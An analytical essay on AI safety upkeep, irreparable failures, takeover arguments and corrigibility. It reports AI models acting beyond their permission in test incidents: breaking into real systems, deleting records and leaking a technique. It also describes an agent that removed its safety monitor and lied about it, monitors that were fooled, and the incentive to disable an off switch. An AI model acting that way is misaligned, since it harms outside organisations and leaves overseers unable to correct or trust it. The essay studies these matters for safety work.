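The American government has also begun to press companies to set up safety teams. On December 3, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to dates for commitments from a September accord. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they are to introduce controls that should monitor models' alignment in critical areas and keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

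| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

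Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish. None of the five sets a budget or staffing level. OpenAI and Anthropic already have staff who monitor their models, so they could probably meet the first deadline with little new hiring.

The board review may matter more. If directors ask every few months whether the safety controls work, managers have a reason to listen to the people who run those controls. That would raise the standing of upkeep without changing anyone's salary, but only if the committee meets regularly and asks difficult questions.

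### Competition, invisible success and paying customers

A company might also underfund upkeep because it is afraid of falling behind, even if it respects its maintainers. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's investor prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and will lose to its rivals without self-improving AI. If competition is the main cause, awards and promotions for maintainers won't help much, but rules that bind every company might. OpenAI's pause in training and its shelved model show that a company can still make some sacrifices alone.

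Safety researchers compete for chips with customers as well as with capability researchers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides computing power among all three. Moving computing power from customers to safety research worsens customers' service now but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Moving it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also keeps the lab longer at each level of danger and makes customers wait for better models. In Gan's baseline simulation, the chance of catastrophe under a plan that took computing power for safety only from customers was within one percentage point of the chance under the best plan that also cut capability research.

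Gan's model concerns safety research under a regulator, so it does not predict what an unregulated company will do. But it suggests another reading of the Superalignment dispute, in which the chips that the team was refused may have gone to serving ChatGPT's users. Kahn does not report who got them.

Then there is the difficulty of measuring harm that did not happen. A capability team can show its managers a higher benchmark score. A maintenance team that has a good year can show them that nothing went wrong, which might also have been luck. Suppose a team cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10 percent to 5 percent. By the formula for comparing two versions of a model on separate tasks, the number of years of operation needed to detect this is:

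$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.95\,]}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

That means a company would need 430 years with the team and 430 without it to learn from its own serious incidents whether the team is worth its budget. It can instead count smaller faults and near misses, which are much more common, and track how many days they take to fix. A manager who looks only at serious incidents may honestly conclude that a good team should be cut.

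Customers can push in the opposite direction. They pay for reliable products, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to repair Claude Code once programmers complained. But customers reward only the upkeep whose results they notice. Sambasivan and colleagues found that clients expected "magic" from AI and gave little attention to the quality of the underlying data. Customer pressure should therefore lead companies to maintain speed and competence well, but to do less well at correcting behavior that harms people other than the customer. It may even discourage repair if users enjoy the fault, as some enjoyed flattery.

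### Does low status make models worse?

Nobody has shown that a shortage of money or staff caused a particular fault in a deployed language model. The Superalignment team lacked computing power, but it did not maintain ChatGPT. A larger team might have tested Claude Code more broadly in the spring of 2026. But one of the bugs got past several kinds of checks, so more of the same checks might not have caught it.

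The two OpenAI releases suggest that authority matters at least as much as resources. HH's testers were right about the model but had no power to stop the launch. By GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had alignment tests and was prepared to act on the results. This comparison covers only two models, though, and GPT-6.1's faults were more alarming than HH's. GPT-6.1 also came two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have made any company more cautious.

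A better test would follow several companies through changes in upkeep staffing. Each would publish how many people and hours it devotes to maintenance, including contractors, and outsiders would score the same kinds of behavior before and after every reorganization. If behavior worsened after cuts and improved after hiring, while competitors that made no changes stayed about the same, low funding would be a likely cause. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organizations work inside the company, with access to its internal data, and track measurements such as how it divides its computing power. They could also collect the staffing figures.

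## Failures that cannot be repaired

More staff and authority help a maintenance team only with failures that someone can still repair. An irreparable failure is one whose harm, or whose cause, no later fix can undo. Three questions help to identify one:

- Can anyone undo the harm?
- Can the developer still reach the faulty system, to change it or switch it off?
- Does anyone remain who is able to fix it?

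If the answer to any of these questions is no, the failure is at least partly irreparable. OpenAI could reach and replace the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, but it could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

| Kind of failure | Can anyone undo the harm? | Can the developer reach the system? | Can anyone still fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death before a fix | No | Yes | Yes |
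| A fault in published weights | Depends on the harm | Not every copy | Yes, in new versions |
| Effects that escape a test | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| A fault that hides from tests | Depends on the harm | Yes | Not until someone suspects it |
| Lost skills and growing dependence | Slowly, if at all | Yes | Fewer people each year |
| A system that resists correction | Depends on the harm | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

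### Deaths before a fix

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family is suing OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him he was bound to suffer. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that they also allege ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he wrote about suicide.

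By then OpenAI had retrained one of its models with guidance from mental health experts and added principles for teenagers to its Model Spec. If the allegations are true, these repairs did not protect him. The allegations alone don't establish whether the repairs were too weak or did not apply to his conversations.

Earlier suits concern GPT-4o. Lawyers filed seven in California in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). The lawyers allege that OpenAI knowingly released the model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The family of another teenager, Adam Raine, alleges that OpenAI had technology that could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and already used it to block requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

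No court has decided whether these claims are true. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California grouped twelve of the suits, including the Raines' (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By December the group had grown to 33. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families can't use strict product liability, which would require them to prove that a defect caused the harm but not that the company was careless. A separate federal suit alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. In April a judge refused to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October.

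Moen (2026) found in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court records, that as of October 25 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's death, the first brought by a family, ended in a settlement that month. In 2025 the judge had let most of her claims go ahead, treating the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Because of the settlement, those claims will not go to trial. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, so a death after such conversations does not by itself show that the chatbot caused it.

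Whatever the courts decide, a settlement can compensate a family and a retrained model may protect later users, but neither undoes a death. Upkeep can only reduce the number of people a fault harms before someone removes it. If λ is the number of serious harms a week, the total is roughly:

$$H = \lambda\,(T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{repair}})$$

Suppose a fault leads to serious harm in one conversation in 100 million, and people have a billion conversations a week. If staff take three weeks to notice the fault and one week to repair it, about 40 people are seriously harmed. Repairing the fault in a day would reduce that number to about 31, and noticing it two weeks sooner would reduce the number to about 20. A company that discovers such faults only through lawsuits may take many months to notice them.

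The company also has to survive long enough to do the work. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after the lawsuits and significant revenue struggles (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes its debts, but such a company may have little money for upkeep.

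### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone with suitable computers can then run it. If the model turns out to have a fault, the developer can release a better version and ask websites to stop offering the old one, but it can't recall the copies on other people's machines. Weights can also spread without a public release. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

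Most users will probably switch to a corrected version if it works better. Some people will keep the old version because they want the fault, for instance if it answers dangerous requests that the new one refuses. Upkeep therefore works much better against an accidental fault such as flattery than against deliberate misuse. People can also fine-tune their own copies, which may weaken a model's safety behavior in ways the developer never sees.

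Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders find and fix faults, and they can continue if the developer goes out of business. If GPT-4o's weights had been published, users who were attached to it could have kept it. But once weights are published, nobody can repair every copy.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own servers for a few months, while it can still roll the model back. This trial period should catch common faults. It helps less against a rare but catastrophic use, which might not occur until years after the release.

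### Real systems harmed during tests

Some of Anthropic's tests did harm outside the company, although testing is supposed to reveal dangerous behavior before it hurts anyone. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

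Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The hosting site automatically removed the software after about an hour, but by then Claude had used it to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model entered another organization's systems and stopped once it realized they were real. That may have been luck, because the model carried on in most reruns. A fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

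Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It halted its cybersecurity tests that day, found three incidents the next day and notified the affected organizations on July 27. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic could initially reach had noticed nothing. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the January incident, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

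Some of this damage can be repaired. An organization can change stolen passwords, and it can restore deleted records if it has a backup, but it can't be sure that copied data will stay private. The affected organizations could do nothing for up to several months because they didn't know about the intrusions.

Anthropic still had access to its models, so it could repair the testing and work on the models' behavior. It added tests and monitoring and set stricter requirements for outside partners. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well such results predict behavior outside a simulation.

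The company also had to correct its own explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to misread evidence that their surroundings were real. Its tests before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, so preventive maintenance is far more useful here than any later repair. But isolation isn't always an option. In a separate test, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions when the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

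### Faults that hide from repair

Studies have found that behavior trained into a model can survive later safety training. For example, emergent misalignment returned when prompts resembled the bad training examples.

Monitoring can fail in a similar way. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that examine a model's reasoning after the event missed Mythos 5's, because that reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behavior reliably. It is therefore sensible to use several kinds of monitor, provided they don't all depend on the model's account of what it is doing.

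A hidden fault may become repairable once someone suspects it. A company can retire a model without understanding what is wrong with it, but the successor may have the same fault if it is trained the same way. Anthropic could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Such reasoning has become less common in Anthropic's newer models, possibly because of changes in training, but without knowing the cause, the company can't be sure it has removed the problem.

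### Losing the ability to repair

Repair requires people with the skill and authority to do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over society without any AI system seizing power.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. Companies pay workers, who spend their wages on things they want, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work better or more cheaply, institutions will need people less and may gradually stop doing what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on their citizens' taxes and so have less reason to listen to them.

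Skills can disappear before AI has taken over a task. Once companies and workers expect automation, they have less reason to invest in training, which makes automation more necessary. Suppose a company has 20 people who can judge a chatbot's medical answers without help from AI. If it loses 10 percent of them each year and trains no replacements, about seven remain after ten years (20 × 0.9¹⁰).

This matters for alignment because AI is taking over much of the upkeep. If an AI grader develops a fault, someone has to be able to recognize bad grading without relying on that grader.

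Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible" because attempts to fix one part of society can weaken another. For example, a government could support people who have lost their wages to AI, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Organizations that kept people in charge could also lose out to competitors that did not.

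All this could happen while every AI system did what its users asked and an AI company's maintenance records looked excellent. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to measure human influence directly, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also propose limits on AI's influence, stronger human control and research on aligning whole societies. But they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

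*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. A team that repaired each disruption separately might not notice that recovery was getting harder. To see the trend, the team would need to compare recovery times over several years.

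The argument is a forecast, and its conclusion is much more speculative than its point about skills. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, institutions would still need people, who could relearn what they had forgotten. An AI company can't stop a whole economy from becoming dependent on AI, but it can keep some of its staff in practice by having them do a sample of the work without it.

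### A system that resists correction

In the strictest sense, losing control of an AI system would mean that people could no longer correct it or shut it down because it was resisting them. This has not happened.

Some people use "loss of control" more broadly. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, applies the phrase to many of the year's incidents. The groups allege that AI agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But a model can do serious damage without permission and still be easy to switch off. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

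The OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it came closer to resisting correction, but OpenAI found out and could disclose what had happened. A company can treat such a case as a near miss, investigate why it happened and test later models for the same behavior. It can also keep shutdown controls, monitoring records and backup copies where the model cannot access them.

These precautions have to work before the system can defeat them. If it could block its own retraining, or copy itself to computers that the developer doesn't control, a rollback would no longer remove it. The developer would have the same problem as with published weights, except that the system itself might be making new copies. Maintainers could then rely only on the precautions they had already taken, and it is disputed whether they would get more than one chance to get those right.

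## Whether upkeep is enough when one failure can be final

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that trial and error, on which all upkeep depends, cannot make a superintelligence safe because people would get only one chance.

### The first critical attempt

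Their argument has four premises:

1. Some future AI systems will be able to kill everyone, or stop people from changing them, if they try.
2. If such a system tries, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
3. Developers can therefore safely test their methods only on systems that lack this ability.
4. Methods that work on those weaker systems may fail on the stronger ones.

The methods therefore have to work the first time developers apply them to a system that could defeat humanity, and a long record of successful repairs doesn't show that they will. Yudkowsky was writing about a "first critical try" by 2022. The book calls the two periods Before and After. After the change, a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed".

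The main dispute is over premise 4. The book's online supplement, quoted in a reader's comment on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), compares the problem to making a co-worker dictator of a country. A trial run as pretend dictator of a town would reveal little, because the townspeople could still overrule the co-worker. An AI system that can't win against humans has a similar reason to behave well even if its motives are bad. Developers could try to trick it into believing it had a real opportunity, but they would need a theory of how its mind works to know whether the trick had worked, and that theory would also be untested.

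This supports the "may" in premise 4, but nothing stronger. One commenter on Barak's post points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that failure is likely, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that the field understands too little to succeed without retries. They accept that engineers with a strong theory sometimes get a space probe right the first time, but they compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could have proposed half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, none of which would have worked.

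Reviewers have questioned how well the book's case fits current AI. Clara Collier, in her Asterisk review *More Was Possible*, traces roughly the first two-thirds of the book to ideas that circulated mostly between 2005 and 2008, long before today's language models. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considers the thesis open rather than refuted.

### Iterative deployment

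The best-known defense of trial and error is OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and using what people learn from each one to make the next safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems such as GPT-2 with great caution. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, developers can learn from releasing one system how to handle the next.

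*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company followed this approach that year with a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first allowed only limited, monitored use by its own staff. The model kept looking for ways around its restrictions, a behavior the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions instead of one at a time. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

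Even this successful repair couldn't undo a leak. The model had published a technique for training small language models, although staff had told it to share its results only inside the company. OpenAI soon closed the public submission, but other people had already seen the technique and used it in their own work. The leak was harmless, but a dangerous technique would have spread in the same way.

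The repair also depended on OpenAI's ability to pause the model, an ability Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lose. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed.

Critics think OpenAI relies too heavily on learning as it goes. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that its approach favors release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives its author's views and not the institute's, adds that continuous progress need not be slow. OpenAI expects AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to change it more than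 it has changed since the 1500s. If capabilities rise smoothly but very fast, a company may not have the weeks it needs to repair one model before the next arrives.

OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In a 2026 policy statement, it called for international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, and cited its chief scientist's call for "extreme caution".

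### Do dangerous problems appear early?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that people have to get the first critical attempt right. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that people can still learn from experiments and failures before that attempt.

Yudkowsky expects many alignment problems, such as an AI behaving well only to deceive its developers, to stay hidden until systems are dangerous. Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. Solving it would let them study the other problems it hides, which they might otherwise never see. He also sees no reason for a sudden leap from weak to strong systems, since developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent. He expects AI to be useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

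Christiano is still worried because companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. This is a serious problem for upkeep that depends on complaints. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery, but they would have no reason to complain about an AI that served them well while it waited for an opportunity to act against them.

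Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, also expects gradual progress to give people "more than one chance to get it right". He finds it unlikely that successive generations of AI systems would hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. He thinks that if people did lose control, they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

A commenter on Barak's post describes how this could go wrong. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide bad intentions once they reach capability level X, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could catch and study deceptive systems only below X, but their methods would have to keep working up to Y. The systems they caught might also differ in important ways from those they missed.

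The order in which AI systems gain dangerous abilities matters more than whether progress is smooth. If they become able to do serious damage before they can hide their intentions well, people should see failed takeover attempts before any that succeed. One commenter suggests that a system with only a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway because it expects a stronger rival to replace it.

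The break-ins of 2026 fit Christiano's and Barak's expectations fairly well, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four cases. But the models were trying to finish assigned tasks, so the incidents are weak evidence of how early a system with hostile goals would show signs of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that companies can learn enough from such warnings. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, compares AI companies with NASA after the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin had made the fire worse. NASA later sent seven missions to land on the Moon, and six succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies, by contrast, just retrain a model until the bad behavior becomes rare.

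That is too harsh as a general description, since Anthropic found that faulty training exercises had led Mythos 5.1 to guess login credentials. But it could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so AI companies can do the kind of investigation NASA did for only some failures.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor question whether the critical attempt will ever come. They treat AI as a powerful tool that people can keep under control, not as a new kind of mind. They expect its effects to spread over decades and organizations to give AI important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important settings.

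The essay "AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and recover from them. It also warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In his slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan concludes that on catastrophic risks "we have work to do but we're on track".

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can reduce the risk enough by controlling AI systems without aligning them. The break-ins of 2026 also weaken their case, because Anthropic's models reached other organizations' computers through a configuration mistake. Being cautious about where to use AI therefore does not fully determine what it can reach.

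If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most failures will remain repairable and ordinary upkeep may be enough. Otherwise, resilience will still help with many smaller disasters, but not with a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover.

### Repairable and final failures in numbers

With repairable faults, faster repair always helps. If f is the number of faults a year, h the harm each does per day and d the number of days before someone repairs it, the expected harm per year is:

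$$H = f \times h \times d$$

Suppose a chatbot develops 12 faults a year, each of which lasts four days and harms 50 people a day. Together they harm 2,400 people a year. If staff repair each fault in two days, the number falls to 1,200.

With a final failure, there is no later day on which to repair anything. If q is the chance of such a failure each month, the chance of getting through n months without one is:

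$$P = (1 - q)^n$$

If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a month, the chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.999¹²⁰, or about 89 percent. That leaves an 11 percent chance of catastrophe, however quickly a company repairs its other faults.

| Monthly chance of a final failure | Chance of none in 10 years | Chance of none in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% | 55% |
| 0.05% | 94% | 74% |
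| 0.01% | 99% | 94% |

A small monthly risk of final failure adds up to a large one if it lasts long enough, but people may learn to reduce it. If the monthly risk started at 0.1 percent and halved every year, the chance of never having a final failure would be about 98 percent. Gradual learning could therefore be enough if the starting risk were low and fell quickly.

Yudkowsky and Soares would object that the risk isn't spread evenly over the months. If alignment methods don't carry over to stronger systems, most of the danger comes from the first system that can defeat humanity, before anyone has had years to reduce it.

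### How dangerous industries prevent failures

Aviation and nuclear power can't learn only from disasters either. Their engineers inspect parts before they fail and build in safety margins so that parts can bear more than their expected load. They also take aircraft and reactors out of service on a schedule for work that can't be done during operation. Staff report near misses, in which something went wrong without causing an accident. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers since 1976.

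Inspection matters most for equipment that people need only in an emergency, because it can break without anyone noticing. If a safeguard fails λ times a year on average and staff test it every T years, repairing it whenever they find it broken, the share of time it spends broken is roughly:

$$U = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

Suppose the control that shuts down an AI system fails once every ten years. It will be broken about 5 percent of the time if it is tested yearly, but only about 0.4 percent if it is tested monthly. If a catastrophe could happen only while the control was broken, testing monthly instead of yearly would cut the risk to a twelfth. Repair speed therefore matters even when a failure would be final, as long as people repair the safeguards before they need them.

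OpenAI also follows these industries in using several layers of defense, so that a dangerous action gets through only if all of them fail at once. Three layers that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss one in a thousand if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if they all miss the same actions.

The loss of the submersible Titan shows the risk of monitoring a danger without a rule for when to stop. *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another page on the book's website, describes how OceanGate took paying passengers to see the wreck of the Titanic, about two and a half miles down, in a vessel with a carbon-fiber hull. The company answered worries about the hull by pointing to sensors that picked up sounds of damage and measured strain.

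In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, warned that repeated dives could weaken the hull and that it might fail within milliseconds, too fast for monitoring to help. He refused to authorize tests with people aboard until someone had scanned the hull for flaws. OceanGate fired him. Two months later, outside experts wrote to the company with similar concerns.

On July 15, 2022, passengers heard a loud bang as Titan was rising. The sensors then recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate did not treat this as an emergency, and the next few deep dives went well. On June 18, 2023, the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard.

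Good maintenance could have interrupted this sequence at several points. The scan Lochridge wanted was a preventive inspection. A fixed limit on the number of dives would have retired the hull on a schedule. The bang was a near miss, and a rule written in advance could have grounded the vessel until engineers explained the new readings. The safe dives that followed were poor evidence that the hull was sound, because each dive could have weakened it further.

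Scheduled work prevented a possible disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001, after inspectors found cracks at other plants, American regulators asked operators to check the fittings in their reactor lids. Davis-Besse's owner negotiated a delay until February 2002. During the shutdown, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the thick steel lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to bear the load, was still holding back the pressure, and it was lucky that the lining had not failed during the delay.

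AI companies could adopt much of this. A company could decide, before training a model, that any attempt to disable a monitor will halt the work until staff have explained the attempt. OpenAI took a similar step in August 2026, when it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But it decided to pause only after one of its models had entered outside systems. A company also needs to protect people who report near misses, since few will come forward if they expect to be treated as Lochridge was.

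The comparison between inspecting steel and testing AI systems has two serious limits. Engineers know roughly how much strain steel can bear, but nobody knows which test result means that an AI system is about to become uncontrollable. An AI system might also recognize that it is being inspected, which steel can't do.

### Corrigibility

All these precautions assume that the system will let people use them. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its developers try to change it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) calls for a system that tolerates shutdown and doesn't deceive or manipulate its developers. The system should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure that any new system it builds is corrigible too, so it would do some of the maintenance itself.

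It is hard to build a system that will let people switch it off, because it can't pursue its goal once it is off. Suppose a system values finishing its work at 100 and being shut down at 0, and expects a 5 percent chance that someone will press the off button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected value is 95. If it disables the button at a loss of 1, its expected value is 99, so it has a reason to disable it.

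Suppose an AI system values continuing to run at 100. If developers made it value shutdown at 150, it would have a reason to get people to press the shutdown button. If they set the value of shutdown at exactly 100, the system would gain nothing by blocking the button or causing someone to press it, but it would also gain nothing by keeping the button working. If the wiring broke and repairing it would use up 1 unit of value, the system would leave it broken. Soares and colleagues examined proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements.

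*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proposes making a system uncertain about what people want. Suppose the system assigns a plan a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of −2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it leaves the decision to a person who knows whether the plan is good, the expected value is 6, because the person will stop a bad plan. The system therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. That reason disappears if it becomes certain that the plan is good, and it may resist being switched off if it assigns a high probability to the person making a mistake.

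In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley suggests training systems to have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, while still preferring to do better in whatever time they have. Early experiments tested the idea in simulated worlds far simpler than the environment of an agent that can write software and use the internet.

Christiano thinks people should not read too much into MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He compares training to animal breeding, and thinks humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behavior, though the method might fail far outside that range.

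Current language models resemble Christiano's example more than Soares and colleagues' mathematical agents, since companies train them into a habit of accepting correction. The habit isn't fully reliable, as the OpenAI agent that removed its safety monitor showed. It is still worth strengthening before other qualities, because people can keep repairing a flawed model if it accepts correction, but if a powerful model doesn't, even a small flaw may become permanent. Developers can measure how often a model accepts shutdown, but they can do this safely only with models they could switch off even if the models refused.
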